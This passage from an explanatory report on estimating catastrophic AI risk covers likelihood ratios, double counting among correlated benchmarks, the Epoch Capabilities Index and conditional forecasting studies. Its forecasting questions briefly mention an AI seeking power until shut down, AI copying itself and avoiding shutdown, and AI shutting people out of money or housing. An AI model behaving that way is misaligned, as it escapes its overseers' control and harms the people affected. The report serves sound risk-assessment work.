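If someone counts the same reading twice, the second use has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, because a person who already knows the result learns nothing by hearing it again. B is a less extreme case. The following invented probabilities give B a ratio of 2 on its own but only 1.2 once the analyst knows the result of A:

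| | Incident coming | No incident coming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes B after passing A | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Passes B after failing A | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Passes B, result of A unknown | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |

Most of B's ratio of 2 repeats the evidence from A. A model is more likely to have passed A if the incident is coming, and models that pass A usually pass B. Once A is counted, B's ratio falls to 1.2, so the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 2.88 and the estimate is 5.6% instead of 8.9%. If B added nothing to A, the combined ratio would be 2.4 and the estimate 4.7%.

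B may still be worth running because its result could be a surprise. If a model passes A but fails B, the likelihood ratio for the B result is 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or 0.53, which would lower the estimate from 5.8% after A to 3.2%.

The prior can also overlap with the indicators. Good gives the example of a juror who treats the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt, even though the accused is there largely because of the evidence presented in court. An expert who put the chance of an incident at 2% last month may already have taken the model's hacking scores into account. Applying the ratio for A to that estimate would then count the scores twice. The safest remedy is to ask what the expert knew when she gave the estimate, and to update only on evidence that has arrived since.

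### The effective number of indicators

With many overlapping indicators, it helps to know how many independent ones they are worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For n equally informative indicators, each pair of which has a correlation of r, the number is:

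effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Ten indicators that each have a correlation of 0.8 with the others count as about 1.2 independent indicators, which is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8). Adding more indicators with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation, or 1.25 in this case.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same expression for combining forecasts in log-odds. It assumes that the n forecasts follow bell curves, are equally accurate and have the same correlation r with one another once the outcome is fixed. Each forecast then keeps a fraction of its weight, 1 ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r].

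Correlation between indicators can greatly change the updated estimate. Suppose ten benchmarks each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and a model passes them all. If an analyst treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and her estimate rises from 2% to 95%. If she adjusts for a correlation of 0.8, the combined ratio is 2 to the power of 1.22, or about 2.3, and her estimate rises to only 4.5%. In Kahn's simulations with up to ten forecasters, assuming independence worked as well as any other method when the forecasters were independent, but its accuracy fell sharply as their correlation and number rose.

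*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows the same loss in an experiment with AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

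Kohli also tried methods that give better judges more weight or estimate each judge's typical errors. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Tuning the weights of overlapping indicators can stop the overlap from exaggerating the result, but these findings suggest it can't make up for the missing evidence.

### How far benchmarks share one general factor

The reason to discount AI benchmarks is that their scores tend to move together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories, so choosing benchmarks from different subjects removes little of the overlap.

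Researchers measure the overlap more directly by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and many interpret it as general capability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 covering academic knowledge, coding, use of long documents and paid professional work. The component captured 79% of the variation among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor captured 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models.

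Other studies find less overlap. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variation in a broader collection of benchmarks, including vision and computer use, to the first component. "Claudiness" is a weaker second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highly. It combines strength on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, with relative weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component's share peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived.

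Kohli uses a version of the effective number that doesn't require equal correlations. It works out as 1 divided by the first component's share, which puts these results on one scale:

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1.3 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About 50% | 2 |
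| Krakauer, 2023 to early 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% | 1.1 |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% | 1.6 |

Krakauer's figures come from tiny samples and can't establish a trend, but they show why no one should rely on a single measurement of the correlation for years.

The remaining variation can still be useful when the effective number is near 1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering about a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. From a model's results on five chosen benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. An assessor who can predict a score that well learns mainly from the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

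Zhu tested whether a general score misses anything by predicting each benchmark of paid work from the other 11. The average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed under a different family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well. For a second capability benchmark, these results make a conditional ratio slightly above 1 more plausible than one of exactly 1, although Zhu predicted other test scores, not harm.

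The formula also requires the correlation between indicator readings with the outcome held fixed, whereas these studies measure the correlation between benchmark scores across models. Newer models score higher than older ones on almost every benchmark, which raises the measured correlation. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%, though the sample was too small to rule out no change.

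Someone choosing between two models released this month should remove that effect, but an analyst tracking the best available model over a year should usually keep it, because general progress is what would push A and B past their thresholds together.

It is also unclear why the scores move together. Epoch AI contrasts a world in which one underlying ability improves everything with one in which developers train many separate abilities at once. The scores would look much the same in both. The difference matters for the cyber example because, if the abilities are separate, a developer could train a model to hack without raising its other scores, and a general index would give little warning.

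### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from the shared factor and combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho and Denain of Epoch AI developed the method with colleagues including two researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the original paper, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

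Most models have taken only some of the tests, so an average would reward a model for taking easy ones. The method instead borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

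A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. The program uses no release dates or computing budgets, and nobody sets the weights by hand. A score close to 0% or 100% has little influence on a model's estimated capability, because a wide range of capabilities would produce the same score. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and gives a 90% range for each result.

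The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. Epoch AI notes that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon" when the index was launched. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person.

Ho and colleagues used the time horizon to test whether combining benchmarks helps. Their combined capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. This is a good reason to use a combined score as one indicator, although the time horizon is itself a measure of capability, and a few single benchmarks did better than the combined score, though on fewer models.

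Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for geolocating images. Developers can also train for particular tests, which would make the index too high. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index that includes hacking benchmarks left out of the general one. An analyst assessing cyber risk could use the general index as one indicator and the amount by which the cyber index exceeds it as another.

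She shouldn't count the general index and its component benchmarks as separate evidence. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, mostly because it contains them.

### Four remedies for double counting

Suppose a model has passed A and B and its safeguards have held. The remedies for overlap between A and B give different results:

| Method | Combined ratio for A and B | Estimate after C |
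|---|---|---|
| Treat as independent | 6 | 8.9% |
| Group, with the ratio for A alone | 3 | 4.7% |
| Conditional ratio of 1.2 for B | 3.6 | 5.6% |
| Shared parent variable with a ratio of 4 | At most 4 | At most 6.1% |
| Discounted weights, correlation of 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

Grouping replaces several indicators with one. The analyst can pick the best benchmark or build a small index, then judge a single ratio for the group. Grouping suits general benchmarks, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict most scores from a few others. But a single group score can hide a surprising result, such as a model that passes A and fails B.

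Conditional ratios keep that information and are exact if the judgements behind them are right. They also allow a consistency check, because the order of the readings mustn't affect the total. If B comes first with a ratio of 2, then A must have a ratio of 1.8 once B is known, since both orders must give 3.6. An expert who gives 1.2 for the second reading in one order and 2.5 in the other has contradicted herself. However, conditional ratios can require too many judgements, because ten pass-or-fail indicators can produce 1,024 patterns of results and nobody can judge a ratio for each.

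The analyst reduces that burden by adding hacking skill to the model as a shared parent variable that she can't observe directly, and treating benchmarks A and B as imperfect measurements of it. She then needs to judge how skill relates to the incident and how each benchmark relates to skill. Bayesian networks extend the idea to longer chains of causes.

The parent also limits the combined likelihood ratio. If high skill is four times as probable when an incident is coming as when one is not, and the benchmarks bear on the incident only through skill, no number of passes can give a ratio above 4. More tests make the analyst surer that the model is skilled, but they don't show whether anyone will use it in an attack.

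Discounted weights need only one extra number, the correlation, and work best when there are many indicators of similar strength. A and B differ in strength, and with a correlation of 0.8 their combined ratio is 2.7, less than the 3 for A alone. Oddly, learning that the model also passed B would then make the analyst less worried. A correlation of 0.4 would give 3.6, the same as the conditional ratio. The accuracy of the discount therefore depends on the accuracy of the correlation, and the leaderboard figures are at best a rough guide to it.

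A sensible approach is to group the general benchmarks into one reading and use conditional ratios for the few remaining specialised indicators. New kinds of evidence are then worth more than new benchmarks. Adding an eleventh benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first ten would raise the effective number of indicators by less than 0.01, while an equally informative but uncorrelated indicator would raise it by 1. Safeguard tests are promising because Concordia AI's results for reasoning models suggest that safety scores don't simply repeat the capability scores.

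### Carrying uncertainty in the ratios through to the estimate

These remedies still leave the ratios imprecise. Good proposed giving each weight of evidence a bell curve instead of a single value. If the errors in the weights are independent, the averages add, and so do the variances (the squared standard deviations).

Suppose the analyst's standard deviations are 3 decibans for A, 2 for B once A is known, and 1 for C. The weights add up to 4.6 decibans, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 4 + 1), or 3.7. With the prior held at 2%, her central estimate is still 5.6%, but the range within one standard deviation runs from 2.4% to 12%. Uncertainty about the ratio for A accounts for almost two-thirds of the variance. Reducing A's standard deviation from 3 decibans to 1 would narrow the range to between 3.2% and 9.4%.

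## Where the weights come from

An analyst can replace the invented ratios for A, B and C with real ones by counting how often each indicator gave warning before past disasters, asking specialists to set the weights by judgement, or asking forecasters how much a given reading would change their forecasts. Nobody can yet do the count for catastrophic AI harm, but economists have done it for currency crises, and their results show how good a weight can be when the data exist.

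### Counting false alarms in currency crises

In a currency crisis, a country's currency falls sharply or its central bank uses up much of its reserves to prop the currency up. In 1998, the economists Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart published a method for predicting such crises. They took monthly data on 20 countries from 1970 to 1995, a period with 76 crises, and tested 15 indicators, such as exports, share prices and how far the exchange rate was from its trend. They counted a signal whenever an indicator crossed a threshold. A signal was good if a crisis followed within 24 months and a false alarm otherwise.

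They graded each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm months with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a signal

The real exchange rate did best. It gave a signal in about 25% of the months before a crisis and about 5% of the others, for a ratio of 0.19. Turned upside down, this is a likelihood ratio, so the record supplies weights of evidence directly:

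| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Likelihood ratio of a signal | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 5.3 | +7.2 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 2.4 | +3.8 |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 2.1 | +3.3 |
| Terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) | 0.77 | 1.3 | +1.1 |
| Lending rates relative to deposit rates | 1.69 | 0.6 | −2.3 |

A noise-to-signal ratio above 1 means that an indicator signaled more often in calm times than before crises, which makes it useless as a warning.

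Kaminsky later combined the signals into an index. Each indicator that is signalling adds the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, so signals from the real exchange rate and exports together give a score of 5.26 + 2.38, or about 7.6. This score is not a likelihood ratio, because under Bayes' rule the two numbers would be multiplied if the signals were independent, giving 12.5. Kaminsky turned the score into a probability by looking up how often a crisis had followed past months with a similar score. This also deals with double counting, because if exports and share prices tend to signal together, the past crisis rates already reflect that overlap.

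The Asian crisis of 1997 was the first hard test. Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo, economists at the International Monetary Fund, checked what three existing models would have predicted in late 1996. Two were of no use. The third, the signals method, gave some information about which countries were at risk, but its forecasts weren't reliable. The IMF began tracking several models in 1999. A 2005 review found that the signals method had predicted crises better than guesswork, rating agencies and private analysts, while the other models' results ranged from unclear to poor.

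Even weights fitted to 76 crises only partly carried over to new ones. One reason is that a threshold strict enough to give few false alarms also often gives no signal before a crisis. The real exchange rate, the best of the indicators, gave none in three-quarters of the pre-crisis months.

For catastrophic AI harm there are no pre-catastrophe months to count, so the bottom half of the ratio can't be calculated. An analyst could count smaller incidents instead. Harford suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that we may learn something about larger risks from smaller, observable losses. In the cyber example, the analyst could test whether high scores on A and B came before months with many AI-assisted break-ins. She would then have to assume that whatever predicts small break-ins also predicts a billion-dollar attack. But the large attack may depend on something the small ones don't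 need, such as a government willing to launch it.

### Expert thresholds for volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists often have almost as little to count. Many dangerous volcanoes haven't erupted since anyone installed modern instruments on them, so nobody knows what the readings look like just before an eruption. BET_EF (Bayesian Event Tree for Eruption Forecasting), which Warner Marzocchi, Laura Sandri and Jacopo Selva published in 2008, fills the gap with expert judgement. It breaks an eruption into steps and multiplies their probabilities:

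P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma is the cause, given unrest) × P(eruption, given magma)

Experts choose the monitoring signals that bear on each step. For the second and third steps, the model goes from signals to a probability like this:

1. Experts give each signal two thresholds. A reading below the lower one is normal and scores 0. A reading above the upper one is fully anomalous and scores 1. Anything in between gets a score z between 0 and 1.
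2. Experts give each signal a weight w, and the model adds up the weighted scores: Z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ.
3. The total becomes a probability: P = 1 − a × e^(−bZ).

With no anomalies, Z is 0 and the probability is 1 − a. The constant b fixes how fast the probability climbs from there.

Suppose a is 0.95, b is 0.3 and the experts have chosen three signals for the final step. Ground uplift has a weight of 2 and is fully anomalous. Earthquake activity has a weight of 1 and is halfway between its thresholds. Gas emissions have a weight of 1 and are normal. Z is then 2.5, and the probability for that step rises from 5% to 55%. If unrest is certain and there is a 60% chance that magma is causing it, the probability of an eruption is 33%.

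With a pair of thresholds, a reading that narrowly misses the upper one still affects the estimate, which avoids a weakness of the triggers in AI companies' safety policies. The model also keeps a background estimate for each step, based on the volcano's geological history and on similar volcanoes. This background estimate dominates while the instruments show little activity, but the signals come to dominate as unrest becomes clearer.

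Three features of the formula would need care when applied to AI. Signals can only raise the probability above 1 − a, so an indicator such as C would have to be reversed, so that it counts as an anomaly when safeguards fail. The weighted scores are added together, so the experts have to lower the weights of overlapping signals themselves. The result is also very sensitive to the constant b, which few people have an intuition for. If b were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same three readings would give 79% instead of 55%.

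Scientists have tried BET_EF in emergency exercises, including one for Vesuvius in 2006 and one for Auckland in 2008. An exercise can show that a method is workable under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the readings are scripted. Volcanologists can at least use eruptions elsewhere to set their thresholds, whereas specialists weighting A, B and C would have no earlier AI catastrophes to draw on.

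### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

It may be easier to ask an expert for a probability than for a weight in a formula. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event occurs, and it yields a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = odds of the harm if the event occurs ÷ odds of the harm now

If a forecaster puts the chance of a major cyber incident at 2% now and at 5.8% if a model passes A, her ratio for a pass is 3.

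McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed this approach for AI in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

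Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each of the 75 questions. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. A later survey added two more of the interview questions and a set of popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

### The value of information

A reading that would greatly change a risk estimate is of little use as an indicator if it is almost certain not to occur. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ranked questions by value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate, allowing for how probable each answer is.

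Let q be the current probability of the harm and p the revised probability after an answer. The researchers measure the distance between them with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

It is zero when the answer changes nothing. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

value of information = P(yes) × D(p if yes, q) + P(no) × D(p if no, q)

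The most valuable possible answer would reveal whether the harm will happen. Its value is the entropy of the harm, −q × ln q − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q), and McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of that maximum. Without this scaling, a forecaster whose initial probability of harm was near zero would give every question a tiny score.

For example, one superforecaster was asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, free movement, the internet, housing or jobs. The forecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance and put the risk of extinction at 0.1% overall and 10% if the event happened. The risk if it didn't happen must then be about 0.05%, because the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 0.1%. The value of information is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020. The maximum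 is 0.0079, so the question scores 25%.

Averaged over the superforecasters, the scores were much lower. These are the five highest from the interviews and the five highest from the platforms:

| Event | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, with no effective response | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or housing by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
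| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI by 2050 because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
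| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But one interview question, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, scored only 0.02%, lower than seven of the ten popular questions.

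The same formula gives 7.6% for the invented figures for indicator A. On average, no question was as informative to the superforecasters about extinction as A is to the analyst about next year's cyberattacks. That difference may be reasonable, since a year is easier to forecast than a century, but it makes a likelihood ratio of 3 a fairly strong assumption.

### When forecasters disagree about the weights

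Averaging can hide how little the forecasters agree. On average, the eight superforecasters said the shut-out event would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. One of them, whose answers appear above, multiplied it by 100, while the other seven averaged roughly no change, so a weight of 13 would represent nobody's view. The geometric mean of the eight multipliers is at most about 1.8, and the median is close to 1. With so few people and such scattered answers, no two questions had significantly different scores.

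Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered some of the same questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters, and they valued different evidence. The most informative question for them was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and demonstrably aligned AI system in 2070, which scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. The two groups also disagreed about whether the indicator on feasible pathogens should raise or lower the risk estimate. Superforecasters would nearly double theirs, while the five experts who answered would lower theirs by a fifth on average. Equal weights don't solve this problem, because they still require agreement on whether an indicator raises or lowers the risk.

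McCaslin and colleagues also looked at double counting. They took four of the leading events, which can occur in 16 combinations, and asked seven superforecasters for the risk in each. The forecasters estimated that the risk would rise 10.7-fold if all four events happened. Multiplying the average individual effects of the four events instead gives a rise of about 1,400-fold, which would turn a risk of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. A few extreme answers inflate the second figure, but multiplying also treats four overlapping warnings as separate evidence. Asking about combinations avoids this double counting but requires 16 judgements for only four indicators.

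In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for indicators that might bring opposing camps on AI risk closer together. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

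They also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The institute calculated that one of the best questions would close about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap, averaged over its possible answers, though a surprising answer could close more. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more only if they saw real demonstrations of danger, and the concerned group would worry less if there were none by 2030.

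The gap persists partly because the two groups start so far apart that agreeing on the weights doesn't bring their risk estimates together. Suppose both accept a likelihood ratio of 3 for some reading, which multiplies each group's odds by 3. The concerned group moves from 20% to 43% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.36%, so the gap in percentage points roughly doubles.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

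Panels of people are slow and expensive, and they get tired. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets out the method. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

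The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four answers, the midpoint of the middle two. On 10 September, the median estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

A median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, as one did in the conditional trees study, which used the average. But it doesn't make the forecasters independent. OpenAI built two of the four models and Anthropic built the other two. Models from the same company probably share training data and blind spots, so the effective number of independent forecasters is likely well below four.

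AIRO also gives a weight for one leading indicator. Each model forecasts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score will land at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This raised the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This is a weight of evidence of 1.5 decibans, half that of a pass on B in the cyber example, so a fairly strong result on a broad measure of capability moves the estimate only a little. To be consistent, the models must also lower the estimate for weaker results.

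This weight is easy to misuse. If the index is high next March, that week's AIRO estimate will already reflect the score, so multiplying the estimate by 1.42 would count the score twice.

Each weekly figure is also a fresh judgement, published without a list of the indicator readings that changed it. In October, Harford reported that AIRO put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, down from 6% at launch. To find out why, a reader would have to compare the models' rationales from different weeks.

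### An expert panel's answers under slow and rapid progress

The institute asks people similar questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents as a three-year survey. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is merely a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The conditional answers come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the unconditional ones from the AIRO launch post:

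| Median expert's assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rows come from the same survey wave and cover the same years, but they are comparable only if they also concern the same event. The conditional question uses five-year periods and counts a catastrophe if more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a period are dead by its end. The launch post describes the unconditional question only as similar to AIRO's, which also uses a 10% threshold but requires AI to be the proximate cause. The events look similar, but with probabilities this low, a difference between "related to AI" and "caused by AI" could matter.

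If the questions do match, the rows allow a test of consistency. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the unconditional answer would be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely each kind of progress is. The implied chance of rapid progress is 24% in the 2030 column, 25% in the 2050 column and 38% in the 2100 column. All three should be the same, because the assumption is always about progress up to 2030. The 2100 figure may be higher only because medians don't average as neatly as one person's answers, or because the experts also expected something between slow and rapid progress.

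Compared with the unconditional answer, rapid progress has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 for a catastrophe by 2030 and 2.1 for one by 2100. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is smaller, but it is based on the far weaker assumption of a good result on one index in six months' time.

The same survey includes a forecast closer to the cyber example. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These losses are a lagging indicator and weak evidence about the chance of a single billion-dollar attack. But the experts also forecast losses for 2026 and 2028, and the actual figures will arrive soon enough to show whether such forecasts deserve any trust.

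### Whether people update as they said they would

Conditional forecasts record what people expect to believe later, but nobody has shown that they go on to believe it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how accurate these forecasts are or how best to collect them. Their forecasters often contradicted themselves at first. For example, someone might put the risk at 2%, give a reading a 50% chance, and say that the risk would be 5% after it. That is inconsistent because the reading alone would contribute 2.5% to the overall risk. The survey checked for this error and asked forecasters to revise their answers, but consistent answers can still be poor predictions of what people will believe.

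Some forecasters' estimates also changed a lot before most of the events were due. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent news or thinking through scenarios may have caused the changes. If an estimate can quadruple in under a year, it's hard to put much faith in a stated multiplier of 1.9 or 2.4.

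Some mismatch would be reasonable. A forecaster who imagines a model passing A has to imagine a typical pass. When a real model passes, she also learns who built it, how far it beat the threshold and whether anyone can download it, and those details may justify a larger or smaller change than the one she stated.

AIRO's factor of 1.42 depends on skill at answering conditional questions, and AI forecasters may be worse at these than people are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that the institute tested this about a year earlier and that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. The experts the blogger spoke to thought current models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and a benchmark to measure the gap was months away.

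Asking forecasters again once the event has been decided would show whether they update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing so after 2030, when many of their questions will have answers. AIRO could provide a test much sooner, because each forecast about the Epoch Capabilities Index comes due in six months and a new one follows every week. The institute would have to keep the original models running after newer ones replace them in the ensemble, and it would have to account for other news in the meantime. A match would show that the models had correctly predicted their own updates, but not that their risk estimates were accurate.

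### Whether short-run accuracy carries over to catastrophes

The case for trusting AIRO rests largely on how well AI forecasts ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and from economic and other data series. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. The leading systems also use specialised tools, and Astral Codex Ten puts general models like those in AIRO about six months behind them.

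A separate tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, finishing 12 points behind, which supports AIRO's decision to use a few strong models.

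Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises a doubt about the market questions on ForecastBench, where entrants see the current market price. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to someone else's good forecast. AIRO's models could not do this for the death of a tenth of humanity, because nobody can give them a reliable market price for it.

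The best evidence on whether short-run forecasting skill carries over to long-run risks comes from human forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, so the institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about the long run. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Short-run skill may still help in judging catastrophes, but an analyst can't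 settle the dispute over risk by basing her weights on who has the better short-run record.

Both superforecasters and experts in the tournament also underestimated AI progress, which bears directly on AI indicators. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in July 2025. AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress too. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and counts this among their underestimates.

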